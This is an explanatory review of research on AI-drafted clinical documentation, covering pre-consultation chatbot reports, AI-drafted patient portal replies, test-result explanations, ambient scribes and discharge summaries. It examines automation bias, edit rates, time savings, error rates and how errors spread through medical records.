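A doctor can also adopt the chatbot's diagnosis without copying any text. For diagnoses, tests and treatments, the researchers compared only how many items the doctors recorded, and that number would not change if a doctor replaced a correct diagnosis with the chatbot's wrong one. The program that read the full notes looked for patterns shared by assisted notes, and doctors in 24 specialties who each adopted a different suggestion might not leave such a pattern.

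Reviewers later compared 576 PreA reports with the specialists' notes. The two agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases. They disagreed in 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, depending on whether reviewers were comparing the history, diagnosis or tests. In the rest, the specialist had not recorded the information, so the two agreed in more than nine out of ten cases where a comparison was possible. The specialists may have reached the same conclusions independently or accepted the chatbot's. Hiding the reports from them for some patients, as Cusacovich and colleagues hid their assistant's suggestions, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

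The specialists thought the reports influenced them. Seventy-two of the 111 called PreA useful or very useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its diagnostic suggestions among the most valuable features. These answers are hard to reconcile with PreA having no influence, although a suggestion can also be useful because it confirms what a doctor already thinks.

### Why the findings differ

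The experiments differed greatly in how often the AI was wrong and in what the researchers compared.

| Study | Wrong AI outputs | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 4 of 18 (22%), planted | None |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 (50%), planted for one group | Physicians with error-free AI advice |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 (30%), planted | The same radiologists with correct suggestions |
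| Cusacovich and colleagues | 51 of 140 (36%), not planted | Consultations with hidden suggestions |
| Tao and colleagues | Not measured | Consultations without a chatbot report |

If PreA was seldom wrong, few notes would have changed even if doctors had accepted everything it suggested. The low rate of disagreement could mean that PreA made few errors or that doctors adopted the errors it made. The trial planted no errors and did not measure whether doctors noticed when PreA was wrong, so its finding is compatible with a high miss rate.

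The patient's presence may also have helped. A specialist who doubted the report could ask a question or examine the patient, while the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment had to judge a draft from written information. Doctors also have a stronger reason to be careful with real patients. The doctors in Madrid could question their simulated patients, though, and still often shared the assistant's errors. Doctors in real clinics also work under time pressure, which tends to make automation bias worse.

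The most important difference may be what happens when the doctor does nothing. Errors in a portal draft reach the patient unless the doctor corrects them, whereas a report on a patient's phone stays out of the notes unless the doctor adds its content. An equally attentive doctor could therefore pass on more errors with the portal drafts. This would explain the difference in results without assuming that the specialists in China were more careful, but none of these experiments compared the two arrangements directly.

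The type of error also affects how easily reviewers catch it. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words are easier to spot than a fluent paragraph about stomach viruses because they often look out of place.

### What simulations can show about harm

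An experiment that randomly assigns right or wrong AI advice can show that wrong advice causes worse decisions. Adding a group without AI advice can also show whether doctors would have done better alone. Systems already in use rarely allow either comparison, and researchers can't ethically expose patients to dangerous advice to test whether clinicians catch it.

The number of wrong decisions in a simulation doesn't show how many occur in practice. An artificially high AI error rate exaggerates the number of bad decisions, but it can also understate the share of errors that reviewers miss, since rare errors are easier to overlook. The lack of consequences could instead overstate that share, since participants may take less care with an invented patient.

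Participants in a simulation also know that their task is to review the output, but clinicians at work may not review all of it. In a 2026 survey, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who used generative AI for documentation reported an average verification rate of 70%. The survey couldn't distinguish sensible skimming of low-risk passages from complacency, or show that unverified errors entered patients' records.

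It is also uncertain how well these results apply to newer models. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4, and Qazi and colleagues and the Madrid trial used GPT-4o. Current models are much more capable and probably make fewer of the errors seen in these experiments, but reviewers may not catch a larger share of the errors that remain.

Whether a missed error harms anyone also depends on what happens next. The parent of a child with ketoacidosis might go to an emergency department despite a reassuring reply, or might wait because of it. A pharmacist might question the misspelled drug name. Simulations usually end when the doctor submits an answer, so researchers can use them to identify dangerous replies but not to count the injuries those replies would cause.

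Trials that follow patients can show whether the benefits of AI outweigh such errors. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, randomised more than 105,000 women to breast screening with AI support or standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. Some radiologists in the trial may have followed wrong AI advice, as those in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment did, but AI-supported screening did at least as well as standard screening on these measures. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

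The PreA trial also involved real patients, but it did not follow their health in this way. Its main outcomes were consultation time, doctors' ratings of the reports and patients' ratings of communication. These can show that the chatbot made consultations shorter and that patients liked them better, but not whether a wrong report ever led to a missed diagnosis.

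## AI-drafted replies to patients in working clinics

Patients write to their doctors much more than before the pandemic. NYU Langone Health's *Digital Health Tools Are Reshaping Healthcare in the United States* (2026) reports that the average patient sent 2.2 messages a year in early 2020 and 5.4 in late 2025, based on records from 2,067 US hospitals that use Epic's electronic health record software. In 2023, hospitals began testing Epic's tool for drafting replies, and most published evidence from real use comes from that tool.

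### From incoming message to sent reply

The software first filters out messages that should not get a draft. Stanford's 2023 pilot excluded messages that were not in English, had attachments or were sent on a patient's behalf. A language model then sorts the rest by category, and each category has its own prompt.

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues studied a hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, where a team of medical and technical experts wrote the prompts. The team tried each version on at least 20 old messages per category and settled on a final one after three to six rounds. All 14 specialties shared the same prompts, which the doctors who reviewed the drafts could not see.

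The software often adds very little information from the patient's chart to the prompt. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) lists what the model received at Ohio State University. For general messages, it got the patient's preferred name, pharmacy, age, allergies and future appointments. It received medication lists and recent test results only for messages about clerical matters, such as a form or a refill. If a patient taking blood pressure tablets wrote about new dizziness, the model would draft a reply without the medication list. The hospital limited the data because of privacy concerns, the cost of longer prompts and limits on processing time. Stanford's prompts also included the last clinic note.

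The AI draft is usually ready before anyone opens the patient's message. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) reports that drafts at the University of California San Diego took about 55 seconds on average on one day in January 2024. If no draft was ready after four minutes, the physician saw the message without one.

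The clinician chooses between the AI draft and a blank reply, and the patient receives only the final text. In a study described in TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages*, most of the 40 patients interviewed wanted to know when AI had drafted a reply.

The health record keeps detailed data on AI drafts and how clinicians use them. To test an automated error checker, researchers at Stanford extracted 246,588 message threads from three months of use. For each message, they could retrieve the prompt, the AI draft, the reply the clinician sent, the date, the sender and the department (*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025)). Audit logs also record when a clinician last opened the message, started a reply and sent it.

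### The first pilots

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises 23 studies, including the first pilots in live health records. At Stanford, 162 clinicians in primary care and digestive medicine had access to drafts for five weeks in 2023. On average, they used a draft for 20% of the replies where one was available. The time they spent reading and writing did not change, but they reported a lower workload and less exhaustion.

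Clinicians may have found it less tiring to start from a draft, even though it took them just as long. But only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed the surveys both before and after the pilot, and those who liked the tool may have been more willing to answer. There was also no comparison group, so the change in exhaustion may have had other causes.

The San Diego study had a better design. Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned some primary care physicians to get drafts immediately or later, so that those waiting could serve as a comparison group. They also compared both groups with 70 physicians who did not have the tool during the study. Across 10,679 replies, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and about the same time replying, and their replies were significantly longer. Some valued the drafts as a starting point or for their empathy, while others found them ineffective,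 too quick to suggest an appointment or excessively nice.

The extra reading time is disappointing for a tool meant to save time, but we would expect it if physicians were reading the drafts. A physician has to read the patient's message either way, and checking a draft adds to the reading. The tool can save time overall only if the physician saves more time on writing than they spend checking.

Use was low elsewhere too. Clinicians used 12% of more than 21,000 drafts in another pilot in the review by Hu and colleagues, and 17.5% in a third. At Ohio State, six primary care doctors volunteered to help test and improve the prompts. Two dropped out early, and the other four all voted against adopting the tool. They said that existing software could do much the same and that reviewing the drafts added to their mental effort.

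Lee and colleagues later analysed 201 of the Ohio State drafts, all written with the most refined prompts. About a quarter had only strengths in how they communicated, about a quarter had only weaknesses, and the rest had both. Drafts did worst at delivering information, where 44% had a weakness and 21% had a strength. The most common problem was failing to address what the patient wanted to know. The two doctors who rated the drafts did not have the patients' charts, so they may have missed factual errors. The drafts also came from GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those available now.

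### How much of a draft survives

Between March and June 2024, 100 doctors at Groningen sent 919 replies and started from the AI draft in 58% of cases. In most of those cases, the final reply had little in common with the draft. Only 227 of the 919 replies (25%) matched at least 10% of the draft on the study's main measure of word overlap. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that some doctors may have clicked on the draft by accident and then deleted it.

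| How the doctor replied | Time before starting | Writing time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| From the draft, keeping less than 10% | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |
| From the draft, keeping 10% or more | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |

These are medians, so the first two columns do not add up to the third. Doctors who kept a meaningful part of the draft wrote faster than those who started from a blank page, but they took longer to begin writing, which offset most of the time they saved. The total times did not differ significantly.

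Doctors also chose when to use a draft, which weakens the comparison, as it does in most studies of this kind. They probably used drafts for different messages from those they answered from scratch. Replies based on drafts were longer, at a median of 54 words compared with 34, so doctors may have sent more information in the same time, though nobody asked patients whether they wanted it.

A larger study from New York used audit logs to follow 75 healthcare workers from October 2023 to August 2024 (*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025)). The workers used 19.4% of drafts overall, and use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined its prompts. The software drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of the messages never received one. Many messages, such as a patient's thanks, may not need a reply, but someone may still read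 the draft.

Turnaround time fell by 6.76% when the workers used drafts. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds, which implies a total of roughly five minutes per message. Turnaround time therefore seems to mean the time a worker spends handling a message rather than the hours a patient waits for an answer.

The time saved also varies by role. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a 2026 review, describes a longer pilot in which staff used 38% of drafts and saved an average of 13 seconds per reply. Support staff saved 23 seconds and clinicians saved 3. Support staff may handle more routine messages, which need less checking. A hospital that reports only the average could suggest that its doctors have gained time when most of the benefit went to other staff.

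### Turnaround and after-hours work at Columbia

The largest of these studies, *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026), covers 983,154 first replies by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University Irving Medical Center between March 2023 and May 2025. The hospital introduced Epic's drafting tool across the organisation in December 2024. Its introduction was associated with an 8.6% increase in turnaround time, but turnaround was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft.

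Headlines about the study seem to contradict each other because they report different parts of this result. Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, leads with the faster replies, and Yesil leads with the slowdown. The 8.6% figure covers all replies after the tool was introduced, while the 29.5% figure covers only those where the clinician used a draft.

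The faster replies do not necessarily mean that drafts save time. Suppose a clinic answers simple messages in 7 hours and difficult ones in 10, and drafts make no difference to either. If clinicians use drafts only for the simple messages, replies with drafts will still take 30% less time. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences between messages, but the record may not show how difficult a message seemed to the clinician.

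This kind of selection cannot explain the overall slowdown, because that figure includes both simple and difficult messages. According to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout*, the researchers think part of the reason is that doctors have to review drafts and sometimes correct them. Other changes at the hospital could also have contributed. The 8.6% figure is more relevant to a hospital deciding whether to switch the tool on, because the hospital can make drafts available but has less control over whether doctors use them.

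The study also examined how often clinicians replied outside working hours. The overall change was 0.61 percentage points and not statistically significant, but two groups of messages showed opposite patterns. When patients asked about test results during the day, clinicians who used drafts were 3.67 percentage points less likely to reply after hours. When patients wrote outside clinic hours, using a draft was associated with a 4.52-point increase in after-hours replies.

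One explanation is that doctors now find it easy to answer evening messages from home instead of leaving them until morning, which gives patients quicker replies but adds to doctors' evening work. A tired doctor replying between other things at home may also check drafts less carefully. The study offers no evidence on this because it did not measure accuracy or patient safety. Its after-hours results are less reliable than its turnaround results because they changed with the definition of working hours.

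### What doctors change, and what models leave out

Poursoltan and colleagues examined which edits to AI drafts take up physicians' time. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, reports that messages involving clinical interpretation took the most time each, while edits about scheduling took the most time in total because they were so frequent.

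A hospital that wants to save time should start by reducing scheduling edits, perhaps by giving the model better information about appointments. This wouldn't make the medical content of the drafts any safer, so a hospital that wants to prevent harm should focus more on clinical interpretation, even though it accounts for less of the total editing time.

Researchers at Dartmouth College studied the content of AI drafts without having doctors use them in practice. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected 146,000 pairs of patient messages and clinicians' replies from primary care. They set aside about 144,000 pairs to train models and used the rest to build three test sets totaling 700 messages. For one set of 300 messages, they compared the AI drafts with the replies clinicians had sent. For the other two, they paid clinicians to write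 the comparison replies.

Their method estimates how much a clinician would have to change a draft to arrive at the reply in the test set. A program compares the two texts sentence by sentence and calculates two shares:

precision = the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply

recall = the share of the clinician's reply that appears in the draft

The final score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A long draft can have high recall because it includes most of what the clinician wanted, but low precision because the clinician would delete much of it. The best commercial model scored 0.26, which the researchers interpret as a 26% reduction in edits.

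The best model came about as close to a particular clinician's reply as another clinician did. The researchers had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages and treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, which gave an average score of 0.24. A low score can therefore mean that a draft is bad or that there are several good ways to answer the patient.

The differences in the replies' content are more informative. The table shows the share of replies that included each type. The model figures are averages for three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers.

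| Content | Clinicians | Models without adaptation | Models trained with TADPOLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medications | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Medical planning | 19% | 82% | 31% |

Without adaptation, the models gave explanations and recommendations where clinicians often asked the patient questions. Seegmiller and colleagues warn that this could lead to overdiagnosis and unnecessary treatment, although they counted only how often drafts contained an assessment, not how often it was wrong. Reviewers also have difficulty noticing when a question is missing, as in the earlier case of the woman with nausea.

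The gap may be smaller in ordinary practice. The paid clinicians wrote without the usual time pressure and had guidance on what good replies contain, including questions, so they may have asked more questions than a busy doctor would.

TADPOLE is the researchers' method for making drafts more like clinicians' replies. It uses a separate AI agent for each type of content, such as empathy or questions about symptoms, to improve example replies. The researchers then train a model on pairs of better and worse replies to make it more likely to write the better kind. The best small model trained this way scored 0.25, almost the same as the best commercial model. Dartmouth's news release says that the researchers applied TADPOLE to six commercial models, but the paper reports using it only on the three small ones.

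None of these results measures how long editing takes, and the researchers say that real editing time still needs to be measured, according to TechTarget's *AI patient portal message may increase clinicians' cognitive burden*. The Dartmouth hospital network does not let the researchers use their models for live messages, so no doctor edited these drafts for a real patient. The score also gives additions and deletions equal weight, although a doctor can delete a paragraph in a second and may need several minutes to write a new one. Tim Burdick, a doctor on the team, suggests in the Dartmouth release that better drafts could save an hour or two of work a day, but that is a guess about future use.

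Drafts from better models should need less editing. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate replies to 51 messages from cancer patients without knowing which system had written each reply. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.27 and 4.39 for two systems the hospital had built on newer models. The clinicians also expected the newer drafts to need less editing, but the study did not measure editing time. The low rates of use in the 2023 and 2024 pilots may therefore be a poor guide to how often doctors would use the best drafts available today.

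### Why a low edit rate is ambiguous

A draft may be sent unchanged because it is good or because nobody checked it, so a falling edit rate does not show that the drafts have improved.

Suppose two clinics each use 1,000 drafts and send 900 of them unchanged. In the first clinic, 20 drafts contain an error, and doctors correct 18 of them and make 82 other edits for style. In the second, 100 drafts contain an error, and doctors correct 30 of them and make 70 other edits for style. The clinics look the same from the logs alone, because both have an edit rate of 10%, but the first has sent 2 wrong replies and the second has sent 70.

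High edit rates don't prove that clinicians check drafts carefully either. Guo and colleagues report that clinicians in real-world pilots needed to edit nearly all drafts before sending them. In one pilot reviewed by Hu and colleagues, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing, so it is unlikely that they were approving drafts without looking at them. But Biro and colleagues' experiment showed that clinicians can edit a draft without checking it carefully.

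The number of words changed in an edit is also a poor measure of its importance. Changing "three weeks" to "four weeks" alters one word but could change when a patient has a test. Deleting a friendly opening paragraph may remove a third of the text without changing the medical advice.

Estimates of how much of a draft doctors keep depend on the formula used. Researchers at Groningen used two standard measures of overlap between the draft and the final reply. For the 302 replies that started from a draft but supposedly kept less than 10% of it, the median overlap was 1% on one measure and 58% on the other, so it is uncertain how many of those drafts the doctors discarded. A hospital that chose the second measure could have reported much heavier reliance on AI from the same messages.

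Time records give limited evidence of whether doctors check drafts for accuracy. Doctors at Groningen who kept a meaningful part of a draft typically took 19 seconds longer to begin their reply than those who started from a blank page. The drafts they kept had a median length of 53 words, about 13 seconds' reading at an ordinary speed. The extra time would be enough to read the draft once, but probably not to check each statement against the chart. Doctors may have done that later, while editing, or may already have known the patient well enough not to need to.

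A very short review time can be a warning sign, since nobody can check a 150-word reply in three seconds. A long review time is harder to interpret because the doctor may have left the message open while answering the phone. To find out whether a low edit rate reflects good drafts or poor checking, a clinic would have to ask other doctors with access to the charts to check a random sample of the unedited replies for errors.

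## AI interpretation of test results and AI-written notes

An explanation of a test result starts from data that the patient may have seen before any clinician did, whereas a reply to a portal message starts from a patient's question. If AI drafts the explanation, it may interpret the result before the physician does.

### Results that arrive before an explanation

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 led to federal rules against information blocking, which means interfering with access to electronic health information. Clinics don't have to release results that nobody has asked for, according to *FAQ Topics* (2021), guidance from ONC, the federal office that regulates electronic health records. But once a patient has asked, an unnecessary delay can break the rules. A policy of holding back lab results until the ordering clinician has reviewed them would probably count as interference, according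 to ONC guidance quoted by HealthLeaders. *FAQ Topics* also explains that clinics can usually agree to a delay if the patient requests one.

Many patients therefore first read their results without a clinician. In a 2024 US survey, 57.6% of patients with recent test results had viewed them in the portal before hearing from their clinician, and only 28% said they were given a choice about this (*Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*).

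AMGA, a trade group for healthcare providers, wants the rules on releasing test results to allow short delays for devastating diagnoses. It is concerned about patients who get such news on a Friday evening and can't reach a doctor until Monday, according to TechTarget's *Do information blocking, test result rules hurt patients?* The same article cites research in which patients accepted seeing results before their doctor had discussed them. If results keep arriving immediately, clinics can shorten the wait only by explaining them sooner, and AI-drafted explanations are one way to do that.

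### Stanford's test-result tool

When the result of a blood test, scan or biopsy ordered by a Stanford physician arrives, the patient can see the medical data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, then drafts a comment in plain language. The physician reads the draft, edits it if necessary and sends it, or ignores it and writes something else.

Shah and colleagues report that Stanford chose this model because it is fast, follows instructions and writes comments that resemble those of clinicians. That resemblance reduces editing but also makes wrong comments harder to spot.

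Ten primary care physicians tried the tool for a month. The developers revised it based on the physicians' feedback, and 24 physicians then tested it for two more months. Stanford described the response as positive when it announced the tool in January 2025, but gave no figures. The team planned to measure time saved and how often physicians used the drafts, according to Armitage.

Shah and colleagues published their survey in August 2025, after a wider rollout in primary care between January and March. Of the 93 clinicians who responded, 85% found the tool easy to use and 72% thought it led to better explanations. Most (83%) expected to keep using it long term, but only 54% thought it was ready for broad implementation.

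Their written comments help explain this caution. Of 16 comments about accuracy, 13 were negative. Comments on completeness were more divided, with six negative and four positive. One clinician said the drafts covered results they had often skipped when writing their own comments, so even an incomplete draft may tell the patient more than a doctor writing without one would.

The survey did not measure how many drafts contained errors, how many of those errors clinicians missed, or what happened to the patients. The time saving was the clinicians' own estimate, with a median of 1.1 minutes saved per result and a range from 5 minutes saved to 3.3 minutes lost.

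The tool may also change how many comments patients receive. About 42% of respondents felt motivated to send comments more often. That could help patients who would otherwise have received none, but it also gives clinicians more drafts to check. One clinician had cut back on using the drafts because patients replied with more questions.

### One result, two meanings

Suppose a 71-year-old man has a blood potassium level of 5.4 millimoles per litre, and the laboratory's normal range ends at 5.1. A result this close to the normal range is harmless for most people. Blood cells can break in the sample tube and release potassium, in which case a repeat test comes back normal.

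But this invented patient's medication list shows that he started spironolactone ten days ago. The drug treats high blood pressure and heart failure, and it makes the kidneys retain potassium. His potassium level may still be rising, and a very high level can stop the heart.

For a patient whose next visit is in three months, an AI draft might read: "Your potassium is slightly above the normal range. This is common and often comes from the way the sample was handled. We can repeat the test at your next visit."

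Each sentence would be reasonable for most patients, but together they could lead the physician to miss the danger. "Slightly" makes the result seem unimportant. The second sentence offers a cause, which gives the physician less reason to look for another. The third puts the next test three months away, and because of anchoring, a physician could improve the wording and still leave that wait in place.

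To check the draft properly, the physician would look at the result and the chart before reading it. She would compare the potassium with earlier values, look at the man's kidney function and check his medication list for recent changes. She would then decide what to do and compare her plan with the draft. She would probably repeat the test within days, reconsider his spironolactone dose and warn him about salt substitutes, many of which contain potassium. If she had only checked whether each sentence in the draft was true, she would probably have missed the spironolactone.

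If this takes a minute, clinicians lose nearly all of the 1.1 minutes they thought they saved. The physician who prescribed the drug might remember it and need only a few seconds, but a colleague covering for her would need longer. One clinician in the Stanford survey found the tool particularly useful when covering another doctor's inbox, but that is also when the reviewer knows least about the patient.

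If the software included the medication list in the prompt, the model might catch the spironolactone more reliably than a tired physician would. Clinicians in the survey asked for more such context, especially from recent visit notes.

### Similar tools, with and without a physician

Stanford built its own tool, but other hospitals can now get one from their records supplier. One supplier, Epic, scheduled a feature that drafts comments on test results with AI for the last quarter of 2025 (Epic, 2025). By September 2026, clinicians at a Houston health system were using Epic's assistant, Art, to draft explanations of lab and imaging results for their own review (Memorial Hermann, 2026).

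Laboratories now also offer explanations of test results that no physician approves first. In March, Quest Diagnostics (2026) launched a chatbot that uses up to five years of patients' Quest lab data to answer their questions about their results. Labcorp followed in May with an app that uses OpenAI's models, according to Fierce Biotech's *Labcorp joins lab results personalization push with 'MyLabcorp' AI app* (2026).

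These tools give patients an immediate explanation without relying on a hurried physician to review it. But Quest's announcement mentions access to lab data, not medication lists. The man with raised potassium might have to mention that he takes spironolactone, and he may not know that it matters. Quest advises users to discuss their results with a healthcare provider, so any physician review comes after the patient has read the AI's interpretation.

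### How much time ambient scribes save

Ambient scribes draft notes of consultations. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026) covered 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received access to a scribe. The study compared changes in working time between this group and the other clinicians.

Access to an AI scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes (10%) of documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes (3%) of total time in the health record per eight hours of scheduled patient care. Clinicians also saw about one extra patient every two weeks, but their work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

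The 16-minute reduction is relative to clinicians without scribes. In the unadjusted figures, documentation time fell by about 7 minutes among clinicians who got scribes and rose by about 7 minutes among the rest. A doctor who starts using a scribe may therefore notice a reduction of less than 16 minutes.

Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved more documentation time (27 minutes), but only about a third of those with access used it that often. Clinicians at four of the five sites chose whether to adopt the tool, so those who expected to benefit may have been more likely to adopt it.

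Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have spent some of the saved time checking notes, answering messages or dealing with test results. The study did not measure this or assess whether the notes were accurate.

### What the notes leave out and invent

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) examined the accuracy of AI-drafted notes in a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. The 31 physicians in the pilot used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes and checked 356 of them for errors.

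| Type of error | Share of drafts | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% | No mention of a CT scan the physician had discussed |
| Invented content (hallucination) | 11.5% | Advice on substance abuse that the physician had not given |
| Real information recorded wrongly | 9.3% | A spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's |

The physicians rated most errors as mild or moderate, but 19 drafts (5.3%) contained one that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

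Physicians rated drafts of their own consultations, usually within a few hours, so they remembered well what had happened. But they could report only the errors they noticed, so the true error rates may be higher.

The scribe's vendor also supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians left 14.9% of these unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another.

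If 5.3% of all 7,545 drafts contained a serious error, about 400 drafts did. If physicians left 14.9% of those unedited, about 60 drafts with serious errors went into patients' records unchanged. The real number could be much lower or higher, because edit rates are as ambiguous for notes as for portal messages.

Many of the edits clinicians make to AI-drafted notes concern medical facts. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 edited notes from the University of California, Irvine. Of 713 edits, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medications. One clinician changed an epilepsy drug's dose from "one pump" to 500 mg. Clinicians clearly read at least parts of these drafts, but the researchers chose only edited notes and did not check whether errors remained.

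Error rates also depend on the unit researchers count. In an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, described in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 1.47% of 12,999 sentences were hallucinated. If errors occurred independently, the chance that a 20-sentence note contained at least one would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁰ ≈ 26%

Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would make the share of affected notes lower than if errors were spread evenly. Still, a substantial share of a tool's notes can contain a false statement even when more than 98% of its sentences are correct.

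Researchers compared 11 AI scribes with human note-writers in five simulated consultations for the Veterans Health Administration. The AI notes were generally worse, and omissions were a particular concern (HealthDay, 2026). This supports careful review of AI notes. However, people make mistakes in notes too, and the study provides little evidence of how AI notes compare with those a doctor writes from memory at the end of a long day.

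### Stanford's hospital-course summaries

A discharge summary records what happened during a patient's hospital stay for the doctors who treat them next. Its central part, the hospital course, describes the patient's problems and treatment. In August 2025, Stanford researchers began a ten-week pilot of MedAgentBrief, a tool that drafts the hospital course. The pilot took place on a 24-bed unit with 11 hospitalists, doctors who specialise in hospital patients.

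TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a tool that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft discharge summaries. Each night, it wrote a draft from the patient's admission history and latest note. It then worked through the other notes in date order, revised the draft, checked it against the notes and added citations. Hospitalists received the drafts by email and could ignore them. They used AI text in 57% of 384 discharges.

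The hospitalists gave feedback on 100 summaries. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two, though, as at UC Davis, these counts leave out any errors they overlooked. They judged that 88 had no potential for harm even unedited, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. That draft said a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but not that the treatment was complete and the oral antibiotics were meant to prevent a different problem (Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*). Independent reviewers decided that the draft posed no risk, though a later doctor could have thought the original infection still needed treatment.

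More than 65% of the physicians thought the tool saved time, and nearly a third estimated that it saved over 15 minutes per summary. The health record's logs showed savings of at most three minutes. This is a reason to be cautious about the 1.1-minute saving reported for Stanford's test-result tool, which also came from clinicians' estimates.

The average exhaustion score fell from 1.75 to 1.20, although scores rose for two of the ten physicians who answered. As in Stanford's 2023 pilot of portal drafts, exhaustion fell without clear time savings, and neither study had a control group.

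Stanford used the tool until April 2026, then switched it off because its records supplier was introducing a similar one. The pilot's safety results do not automatically apply to the replacement, which may use a different model, prompts and checks. The researchers plan to develop a way to evaluate vendors' tools.

AI summaries need to be compared with summaries written by people. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised AI-written and physician-written summaries of 100 admissions to meet a quality standard. On average, they changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physician-written text.

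*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions in an audit of 50 AI drafts. When six physicians wrote notes for the same cases by hand, they left out the same item 58% of the time, which suggests that many of the omissions were minor. One draft also included a made-up splint and dressing. Five of the six physicians removed them, but the least experienced left them in.

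Editing AI drafts doesn't always save clinicians time. In a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital, physicians who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute faster than those who wrote their own, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who edited AI drafts took longer over referrals (*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*).

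### How an error spreads through the record

Once a clinician approves a note, other people and programs use it as a source. Suppose the physician at UC Davis had missed the false statement that the patient had diabetes. Before the next visit, another doctor might read an AI chart summary that lists diabetes. If the patient later wrote about blurred vision, an AI-drafted reply might discuss blood sugar. A hospital summary might then list diabetes and cite the original note.

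Each document would seem to confirm the others, although all of them depend on the same mistake. The citation would correctly show where the statement came from, so it would not reveal the mistake. Checking a summary against the notes can catch errors that the summary introduced, but not errors already in the notes.

Adding more reviewers would help less than it seems, because if the second and third reviewers check the diagnosis against the chart, they will find it there and have little reason to doubt it. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing the error, only one in eight such errors would get past all of them, but reviewers who rely on the same chart are not independent.

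Clinicians use Epic's AI summaries of patients' medical information more than 16 million times a month, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. Epic also planned a feature that gathers medications, results and other details for answering a patient's message. AI summaries can introduce errors. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases.

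When a draft leaves out uncertainty about a diagnosis, the error can spread in the same way. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians often changed "due to" in a draft to "likely due to". In one note, a clinician replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory muscle and skin disease, with a suspected drug reaction after a negative test. If the clinician had missed this, the next doctor might have treated the wrong disease or stopped looking for the right one. Some of Stanford's hospital summaries also left out uncertainty about a diagnosis.

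Errors could spread from note to note long before AI scribes, because doctors were already copying old text into new notes. New information can correct an error, as when a blood test shows normal sugar levels or a patient reads the note and objects. None of these studies followed an uncorrected AI error into later care, so it is unclear how often such errors spread or lead to a wrong decision.

Omissions can carry over too. If the spironolactone had been missing from the man's chart, a careful physician could have checked every line and still agreed that follow-up on his potassium could wait three months.

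## Trials and practice in therapy and coaching

A doctor who doubts an AI comment on a potassium result can look up the number, but a therapist often has nothing comparable to check, because the meaning of a session can lie in a client's tone or a long silence. How much a therapist can check also depends on the AI's task.

### Where AI can work in therapy

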